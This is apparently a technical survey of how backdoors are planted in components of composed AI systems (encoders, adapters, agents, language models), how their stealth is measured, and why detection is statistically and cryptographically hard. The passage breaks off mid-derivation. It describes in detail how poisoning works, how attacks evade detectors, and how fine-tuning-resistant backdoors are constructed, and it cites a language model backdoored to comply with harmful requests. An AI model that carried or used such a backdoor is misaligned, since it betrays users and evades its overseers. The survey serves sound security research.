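# Stealth of Backdoors in Modular and Composed Machine Learning Pipelines

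## How AI systems are assembled from parts, and what a backdoor in one part is

In machine learning, a backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly for years, then misread one with a yellow sticker on it. Researchers first studied backdoors in single models, but many AI products consist of several separately made parts, often from different suppliers. A backdoor in one part can change what the whole product does.

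A component is any such separately made part: an encoder, a retriever, an adapter, a tokenizer (which cuts text into units for a language model), a language model or a tool. A composed system is one whose output depends on several components. Engineers use a similar term, "compound AI system", which the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as a system that tackles a task with multiple interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds to the definition the control logic that decides which component handles each input. "Composed system" is slightly wider because it also covers models merged into a single set of weights, where no components interact at run time.

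### Four ways of composing a system

In the simplest arrangement, models run in sequence, each working on the previous one's output. Systems that read road signs from a car's camera are a common example. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) experimented on one made of three networks. The first turns the camera image into numerical features, the second uses them to propose regions that might hold a sign, and the third classifies each region as a type of sign or "no sign".

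Many systems instead share one pretrained encoder. An encoder is a model that turns a raw input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, which other models can use more easily. Training a good encoder is expensive, so developers train it once and use it for many tasks. Apple describes a single image-analysis model of this kind in the iOS 16 generation of its software. The apps and features that shared it included Photos, the camera, Spotlight search, Notes, and apps by outside developers.

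Components can also be merged into one. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation") is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a large model for some purpose. Someone who runs an open language model might download one adapter for answering medical questions and another for a friendlier tone, and add both to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a merge that combines two adapters by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The result is a single set of weights, so there is no point between the parts where a tester could observe data passing from one to the other.

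The remaining arrangement is the agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. A simple example is a financial assistant that looks up a company's latest results before answering a question about its income. This lookup is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as pairing a model with a separate retrieval system that finds relevant information and places it in the model's context. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general agent as a loop of planning, memory and tool use. The plan, the retrieved passages and the tool's reply all go back into the context, where they can influence every later step. Agents also draw on an unusually large number of suppliers. *A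 Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates, training datasets and community plugins among the parts that can come from outside.

For a system of two parts it helps to write

$$y = g(f(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, say a photograph of a skin lesion. The encoder $f$ turns it into a feature vector $f(x)$, and the classifier $g$ turns that vector into the output $y$, "benign" or "malignant". The encoder is upstream of the classifier because it produces the data the classifier receives, and the classifier is downstream of the encoder. (Some early papers swap the letters $f$ and $g$.) Systems that share an encoder can be written $g_1(f(x)), g_2(f(x)), \dots$, with the same $f$ upstream of every classifier.

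The notation fits the other arrangements less well. In an agent, the retriever supplies text to the language model, which then writes the retriever's next query, so each is upstream of the other at different times. Merging two adapters that add $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to base weights $\theta_0$ gives roughly $\theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and neither adapter is upstream of the other.

### What a backdoor is, and how training data teaches one

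Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model as one that supports two tasks. Its main task is to give the correct answer $y$ on a clean input $x$, which lacks the trigger, and the attacker's task is to give the attacker's answer $y^*$ on a triggered input $x^*$. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, an object in front of the camera, or something that occurs in inputs nobody has tampered with. In one of their examples of this last kind, a model rates every film review containing a certain name as positive.

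The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker controls part of the training data. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copies' labels, so that a marked 1 might be labeled 5. Then they trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together. Training adjusts the network to fit all its labels, and here it can fit them only by treating the bright pixel as a signal that overrides the shape of the digit. In networks with such backdoors, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the mark.

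The network's error on clean digit images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some versions slightly below it. On marked images, it gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

The road-sign reader behaved much the same way, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three versions, trained with three different stickers, each misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the system without a backdoor. But in the version whose sticker showed a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer could have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

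An attacker needs little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to a face recognition training set of about 600,000, and the trained model identified inputs containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen person more than 90% of the time. They also showed that a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, could serve as a trigger.

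A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text without it; 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, because it is easy to measure during training. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

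### Three problems that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an input modified to make a model get it wrong. Nobody has tampered with the model, so the attacker has to search for a weakness that training left by accident. A backdoor attacker puts the weakness there in advance and can therefore pick a convenient trigger. The adversarial attack most similar to a backdoor is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools an unmodified model on almost any input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a backdoor with the same effect requires more of the attacker, who must change the model as well as the input. But the backdoor's trigger can be as small as one pixel, or it can be something that already occurs in ordinary inputs.

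Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov agree only in part, because a model whose output is guaranteed not to change when its input changes slightly also resists backdoors whose triggers are equally small changes. Such a guarantee does not cover triggers that are physical objects or combinations of words.

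Ordinary data corruption, such as careless labelling, has no trigger, so its errors appear on normal inputs and a test on held-out data can catch them. The same kind of test can catch some deliberate poisoning. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10% of the data and caused a target class to be misclassified 99% of the time. Because the errors did not depend on a trigger, a validation set would have revealed them.

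Malicious code in a model file is different from a learned backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) cites work that hides malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights while preserving the model's behavior. The danger in that case is that the malware runs on the user's computer, whatever answers the model gives. A learned backdoor consists only of weights, which are used in the same multiplications as any others, so a scanner that searches files for executable code will not detect it. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly recommend scanning model files for some supply-chain risks, and say that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches.

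### From single models to suppliers

Vassilev and colleagues credit *BadNets*, posted in August 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack, and describe the face recognition work of Chen and colleagues as concurrent. That same month, *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017) gave the warning most relevant to composed systems. It found that 3,738 of 27,123 active machine learning projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 13.8%, used at least one of seven popular pretrained components. Most such components came from third parties and followed no common standard. The paper also tested attacks on two medical systems built around such components, and further experiments on reused models followed in 2018.

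Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through training code. Their attacker contributes code to a training library that others use, and changes how it calculates the loss, the number that measures how wrong a model is and that training tries to reduce. The altered code adds the trigger to copies of the images it processes and adds a second loss for the backdoor task. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and the model can acquire the backdoor even if the victim's training data is clean. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack succeeded on over 99% of triggered images, evaded three kinds of defence, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Careful review of the training code could expose the attack.

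Research has since expanded to general-purpose encoders, adapters, merged language models, and agents. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) traces a line of attacks on encoders, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) is an example of the work on adapters and merged models.

### The supplier threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and know. In the supplier threat model, the attacker controls one component and can't see or control the rest. *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, October 2017) describes this model for the two-part system above. The attacker publishes a doctored encoder $\hat f$. A developer downloads it by mistake, attaches a classifier $g$, and trains either the classifier alone or the whole system. The attacker doesn't know what $g$ looks like or which kind of training the developer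 will choose.

A developer can introduce a backdoored component while building the system, when several variants of the same component are available and there is little time to vet them. The backdoor can also arrive later in a routine update. Zhang and colleagues add that a backdoored component may be contained in another component, so the developer never chooses it.

The effect of a changed feature vector depends on a classifier that the attacker has never seen. Both 2017 papers therefore use a stand-in classifier, trained on data resembling the developer's, and report that its exact form hardly matters. The attacker then changes parameters that strongly affect the encoder's output for the target image but barely affect its output for others. In a skin cancer screening system, Zhang and colleagues forced the misdiagnosis of chosen patients every time by changing about 3.3 in every thousand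 of the encoder's parameters, each by less than 0.001. Classification accuracy for everyone else changed by less than 2.5%.

This result is narrower than it sounds. The attacker had some of the developer's training data, and Ji and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that medical datasets are often partly public. The trigger was also one particular patient's image, which is less flexible than a sticker that works on any stop sign.

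The same threat model applies to agents. Feng and colleagues represent an agent by its planning, memory and tool components, $(P, M, T)$, and an attacked agent as the same triple with one component replaced, for example $(P, M_\tau, T)$, where $\tau$ is the trigger. The trigger can enter through a different component from the compromised one. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, distinguishes where an attacker plants a backdoor from the channel that carries its trigger. For example, a robot may misbehave because of something its camera sees, even though the camera software is sound and the backdoor is in a language model later in the pipeline.

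A compromised component is hard to find by testing. Suppose a developer has built $g(\hat f(x))$ and tests each part separately. Nobody has altered $g$, so it passes. Even when the system fails, $g$ may be working correctly. If the altered encoder gives it a vector that looks like a speed-limit sign, "speed limit" is the right answer for that vector. The encoder $\hat f$ also passes, because on clean inputs its vectors are close to those of an unaltered encoder. Testing the assembled system on clean inputs does not help much either, because $g(\hat f(x))$ and $g(f(x))$ nearly always agree on them. They differ on a triggered input $x^*$, but the developer does not know the trigger.

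## What stealth means for one part of a system, and how it is measured

Researchers call a backdoor stealthy if it is hard to notice, but they use the word for at least four different claims:

1. The altered component scores normally on clean inputs.
2. The whole system and its other components score normally on clean inputs.
3. On triggered inputs, tasks that the attacker did not aim at still come out right.
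4. Detectors that inspect weights, internal activity or behaviour find nothing.

Any of these can be true while another is false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

### A toy system with three components

Suppose a photo app uses an encoder $f$ to turn each photo into a feature vector. A filter $g_1$ uses the vector to decide whether the photo may be published, and a sorter $g_2$ uses the same vector to put the photo in one of four albums (people, pets, documents or scenery). The developer has unknowingly downloaded an altered encoder $\hat f$ from an attacker, who wants every photo that shows a small yellow sticker to pass the filter.

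Before releasing $\hat f$, the attacker tested it on a public collection of animal photos, where it did as well as an unaltered encoder. That collection contains no documents. If the attacker's changes damaged the features that represent printed text, the sorter will file receipts under scenery, even though the encoder scored normally on the photos. Conversely, the altered encoder might be worse at telling dog breeds apart, which lowers its benchmark score but makes no difference to an app that only has to recognise pets.

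Even if the app handles all clean photos correctly, the sticker can still cause errors in the sorter, which the attacker never considered. $\hat f$ gets stickered photos past the filter by giving them all nearly the same vector as some harmless photo, such as one of a cat. The sorter then puts them all in the pets album. A user who finds a photo of a car there has a clue that something is wrong. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, call such side effects "backdoor complications" and found them common when people reuse a backdoored language model for new tasks.

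A more careful attacker could train the encoder so that the sticker affects only the features that matter to the filter. Users would then see nothing odd, but a few of the encoder's weights might respond strongly to yellow squares and little else, and someone examining the weights could find them. A detector can also miss a backdoor that ordinary tests would expose. For example, a detector that searches for small patches would find nothing if the trigger were a faint tint over the whole photo, even if the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean photos by five points.

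### A measure for each claim

Let $h$ stand for whatever the evaluator is testing, either a component or the whole system, and $\hat h$ for the version with the backdoor. The clean performance gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{score}(h) - \text{score}(\hat h), \quad \text{both on clean inputs.}$$

If the unmodified version gets 95.0% right and the backdoored one 94.8%, the gap is 0.2 percentage points. An encoder produces vectors, which are neither right nor wrong, so the evaluator has to attach a classifier and measure its accuracy instead. An average can also hide a drop in accuracy on one kind of input, as it did for the clean speed-limit signs in *BadNets*.

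The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of $N$ triggered inputs $x_1^*, \dots, x_N^*$ that get the attacker's answer $y^*$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat h(x_i^*) = y^*\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Although this quantity doesn't measure stealth, a claim of stealth means little without it, because a backdoor that hardly works is easy to hide.

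For off-target change, Zhang, Shen and colleagues compare how often a model gives each label with and without the trigger. Let $P(k)$ be the share of triggered inputs that get label $k$, and $Q(k)$ the share of clean ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

which is zero if the trigger leaves the shares unchanged. Suppose the sorter divides clean photos equally among its four albums, but puts 97% of stickered photos in pets and 1% in each of the others. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.22, close to the maximum of 1.39 for this case.

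The divergence compares totals, so it can miss changes to individual photos. If the sticker made the sorter swap the labels for people and pets, the totals would stay the same and the divergence would be zero, although half the photos would be in the wrong album. Counting the photos whose label changes when the sticker is added would catch this.

Detector separation concerns the fourth claim. A detector gives each item a suspicion score $s$. The items may be whole models, if the detector searches for backdoored encoders, or single inputs, if it searches for stickered photos. If $b$ is a randomly chosen backdoored item and $c$ a randomly chosen clean one, then

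$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(b) > s(c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(b) = s(c)].$$

For example, suppose three backdoored encoders score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored encoder has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean encoder, so the AUROC is 89%.

An AUROC of 50% means that this detector's score is no better than chance, but another detector might still succeed. If the AUROC is far below 50%, reversing the score gives a good detector. Even a high AUROC may not be enough in practice if backdoors are rare. Suppose one component in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored components but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Scanning 1,000 components would then produce about 50 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

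### Success on a component and success on the system

An attack can succeed on one component and still fail in the full system. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack that trains an image encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same vector as a reference picture, such as one of a truck. Matching the vectors is enough for the attack to succeed on the encoder, but the attacker also wants the downstream classifier to label triggered images "truck", which it does only if it recognises the reference picture as a truck. With three different reference pictures of trucks, the classifier labelled 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% of triggered images "truck".

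Other components can also damage the trigger before it reaches its target. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied face recognition systems in which one component checks that a face belongs to a live person rather than, for example, a printed photo. One optimised trigger fooled both of the liveness checkers they tested every time. It failed in the full system, probably because an earlier step damaged the pattern by rotating and cropping each face to a standard position. They therefore measure success for each component and for the whole system. Their "Survival Rate" for the whole system is the product of the rates at which faces pass each stage.

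A low success rate on a component can also understate the danger. If a backdoored tool misleads an agent in 10% of triggered calls, and the agent makes 20 such calls during a task, the chance that the tool misleads the agent at least once is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, provided the calls are independent.

### How many test items a small gap requires

Attackers try to keep the clean performance gap small, and small gaps are hard to measure. The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are tested on separate sets of items, each set needs about

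$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For accuracies of 95.0% and 94.8%, this comes to about 190,000 items per model. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos that many backdoor experiments use, has only 10,000 test images. With 10,000 items per model, the smallest gap that the test would reliably detect is about 0.9 points.

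Giving both models the same items helps, because neither model can then do better just by getting an easier test. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. What matters is the share $d$ of items on which exactly one of them is right. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that such a paired test can detect. Rearranged to give the number of items, it is

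$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

For the same gap of 0.2 points, the number depends heavily on how often the models disagree:

| Share of items on which exactly one model is right | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 9.7% (the models' errors are unrelated) | 190,000 |
| 4.8% | 93,000 |
| 2% | 39,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 |
| 0.2% (the smallest share possible with this gap) | 4,000 |

The 4.8% row follows from a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), based on comparisons of many pairs of language models. A backdoored model that started as a copy of a clean one should agree with the original more often than two unrelated models agree with each other, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for it. But only someone who has the clean original can compare the two.

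Language models add another kind of noise, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang finds that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

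Many published comparisons use far too few items. Lin examined methods for answering questions about long videos, where reported improvements are often between 1 and 5 points on a few hundred questions. In one of Lin's own comparisons, the two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, and the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from a test of 900, more than a third reversed the direction of the difference found on the full test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a similar example from language processing, in which a test of 500 items has statistical power of only about 25%, and a test of 2,000 would have nearly 80%.

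A paper that reports "no significant loss of clean accuracy" may have used a test too small to detect one. A claim that the backdoor does no harm needs evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. One of Lin's comparisons gave a difference of 1.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.7. This interval rules out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3.

None of these calculations helps to find the trigger. If it occurs in one input in a million, the chance that it appears at all in a test of 10,000 items is

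$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

A test set would need about three million items to have a 95% chance of containing the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared once among 10,000 items, it would change the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the evaluator would have to pick out that one error from about 500 ordinary ones.

### What to compare the scores with

A single clean model is a poor baseline for measuring a gap, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds, and accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. This half-point difference is larger than the gaps in many backdoor papers.

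*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose scores differed by more than a point on the same test set, but argues that the models were about equally good. Seeds that did well on the test images had almost no advantage on new ones, so a larger test set would remove most of the variation. This may not be true of fine-tuned language models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the low score came mostly from a sharp drop on logic questions. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such drops happen.

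Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of models to train on each side of a comparison. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

models of each kind, where the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% and 80%. If $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.2 points, that means about 16 clean models and 16 backdoored ones. A laboratory can train that many small image classifiers, but few could afford it for a large encoder.

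The clean model should also have had the same amount of training as the backdoored one. In *BadEncoder*, a classifier for photographed house numbers was 58.5% accurate with the clean encoder and 68.9% accurate with the backdoored one, probably because the attacker had trained the encoder further while planting the backdoor, which improved its features for this task. Unless the clean encoder gets the same extra training, the benefit of that training could hide damage that the backdoor does.

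An evaluator must also test the clean system on triggered inputs, because it will give the attacker's answer for some of them anyway. In one *BadEncoder* experiment, the clean system did this for 46.1% of triggered house numbers, since the attacker's target was 1, the most common digit in the collection. The backdoored system did it for 97.6%, so the backdoor added about 51 percentage points. Even in a balanced test with ten classes, a trigger that does nothing would appear to succeed about 10% of the time, unless the evaluator leaves out images that already belong to the target class.

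The trigger may also fool a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) note in *Mithridates* that a large patch, or an added object such as a tennis ball, can make an unmodified classifier give the wrong label. They consider a backdoor pointless if its trigger is so large that it would work on a clean model. Off-target change should also be checked against a clean model, since inserting a trigger word into a sentence can alter that model's answer too.

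### Hiding in inputs, activations and parameters

The fourth claim, that detectors find nothing, depends on what they examine. A trigger can be hard to see in the input. It can also be hard to find in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, if triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations. The backdoor can be hard to find in the network's weights if no small group of them stands out.

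Most attacks hide only in the first or second of these places. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that even attacks with invisible triggers or well-hidden activations left prominent neurons in the network. Defences that find and remove such neurons worked well against these attacks. Xu and Koffas suspect that an invisible trigger can make a backdoor more conspicuous inside the network, because such a small change to the image needs especially influential features to alter the network's output.

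They then built an attack, Grond, that avoids this weakness. During training, it repeatedly prunes the neurons most sensitive to small changes, which spreads the backdoor across many neurons. It resisted the defences much better than the other attacks.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten attacks, including Grond, in all three places, using 76 combinations of attack, image dataset and amount of poisoned data. The table gives the average position of five of these attacks on a scale from 0 (the smallest measured trace) to 1 (the largest).

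| Attack | How it works | Input | Activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a visible patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Slightly coarsens the image's colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Adds patches, and trains on some triggered images with correct labels | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | Adds a faint pattern and prunes sensitive neurons | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
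| DFBA | Edits a few weights of a finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest trace in the input, Adap-Patch in the activations, and Grond in the parameters. Across all 76 combinations, attacks with less visible triggers had a weak tendency to leave more conspicuous traces in the parameters (a rank correlation of −0.24, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). This is weak evidence for Xu and Koffas's suspicion, because many of the combinations share an attack and so are not independent.

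A small trace can also mean that the attack failed. With 5% of the training data poisoned, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of triggered images in one collection, and the trigger's effect on the network's final layer was 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, the effect fell to 0.39, but the attack succeeded on only 1% of triggered images. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking with only the attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, and again with a limit of 80%. The same three attacks ranked best both times, although at the 80% limit two of them had only one successful combination left.

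How stealthy an attack appears also depends on the measure. DFBA uses a single channel, or pattern detector, in each layer. It scores 413 on CIFAR-10 under a measure that reports the most affected channel in the last layer, while every other attack scores 14.3 or less. But it ranks as less conspicuous than BadNets under a measure that averages over all the channels in that layer.

All of these experiments used standalone image classifiers. In a composed system, each component has its own input. A sticker that barely changes a photo may greatly change the vector that the encoder passes to the filter, so a trigger that is hidden in the photo can be obvious in the filter's input. A developer could look for this by recording the vectors passed between components. Merged adapters pass no such vectors, so the developer would have to search the merged model's activations and weights instead.

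Most of the measures require the trigger or the poisoned training data, so they are useful to researchers but not to someone who has just downloaded a component. Tajalli and colleagues used only one measure that can be computed from the weights alone, an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify its input. It works only for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, not for the transformers behind most language models. It was also the least stable measure. When the researchers retrained four attacks with five random seeds, its rankings of the attacks were practically unrelated from one seed to the next.

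## What mathematical results say about detecting a backdoor by testing or inspection

A better detector may find a backdoor that an existing one misses. Cryptographers try to settle such questions by proving that every efficient test must fail if some well-studied problem is hard to solve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to backdoors. In its leading example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few of the least important digits in the application.

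### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a clean model $h$. The attacker's procedure produces a backdoored model $\hat h$ and a secret key, which the attacker can use to turn any input into a triggered input close to it. A test $T$ examines one model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[T(\hat h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|.$$

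A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$, such as the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or one over any other polynomial in $n$.

A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, like a customer of a hosted model. A white-box tester, such as a developer who has downloaded the model, can also read every weight.

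Under this definition, the AUROC of any efficient detector must be within a negligible distance of 50%. Suppose a detector gives each model a suspicion score. A tester who can train clean models could train one, score it and the unknown model, and guess "backdoored" if the unknown model scores higher, tossing a coin for ties. The tester would guess "backdoored" half the time when the unknown model is clean, and with probability equal to the AUROC when it has the backdoor. The distance between these two probabilities is the test's advantage, which the definition requires to be negligible.

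### A digital signature as the trigger

The black-box construction works on any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

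The attacker treats part of each input as a possible signature. An input then has the form $(w, y, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ occupies the bits set aside for the signature, $y$ is a single bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and $w$ is everything else. With $+1$ for "approve" and $-1$ for "refuse", the backdoored model is

$$\hat h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

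To get a loan approved, the attacker sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most one more bit than the signature contains. A 2,048-bit signature would fit easily into the lowest-order bits of a photo's pixels.

The backdoored model $\hat h$ can differ from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. This holds even if the tester can read the code of $\hat h$, because the code contains only the verification key, not the signing key. The difference in the models' performance on ordinary inputs is also negligible, since otherwise a tester could find an input on which they differ by trying ordinary ones.

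The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction does not hide the signature check, so someone who inspects the model may notice it, but they still could not produce a triggered input.

Fine-tuning does not always remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with a yes-or-no output so that fine-tuning has no effect on it. They place three copies of the network side by side and output the majority vote. Slightly changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone. Here that effect is always zero, so no weight changes, which a developer might find suspicious.

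### A backdoor that survives inspection of the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big),\qquad \phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

The method draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the numbers $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then trains only the weights $w_i$.

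The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. The trigger consists of adding $s$ to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, so

$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx-\phi_i(x)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The whole sum changes sign, so "refuse" becomes "approve". This works on every input only if the sum is never too close to zero, which the theorem assumes.

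For anyone who doesn't know $s$, telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption standards on them. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data. Anyone given the vectors could finish training the model and then test it, so an efficient test for backdoored models would give an efficient test for the vectors.

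The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the company followed the algorithm would therefore not help the client unless it also covered the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly. They also construct a similar backdoor, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

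The theorem describes what happens as the problem grows and does not give a security level for a model of a particular size. For an input of $d$ numbers, the attacker can choose a trigger that changes only $d^{1/c}$ of them, for any whole number $c$. With a million numbers and $c=3$, the trigger changes 100 of them. But the lattice problem that protects the key then also has a dimension of only about 100, so a smaller trigger means weaker protection.

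Two further weaknesses make this backdoor less useful to an attacker. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can obtain $s$ by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides.

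In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor without special software, using two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their statistical tests on the weights and the models' behaviour found no difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests check the implementation more than the theorem, because passing a few standard tests does not show that the backdoor would pass every efficient test. The researchers did not try to reproduce the proof of hardness.

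### Deep networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their models have the form $g(Ax)$, where $A$ is a random matrix that turns an input of $n$ whole numbers into a shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training sets only $g$, which can have many layers.

The attacker first picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and then draws the rows of $A$ at random, subject to the condition that $Az$ is almost zero. It follows that

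$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

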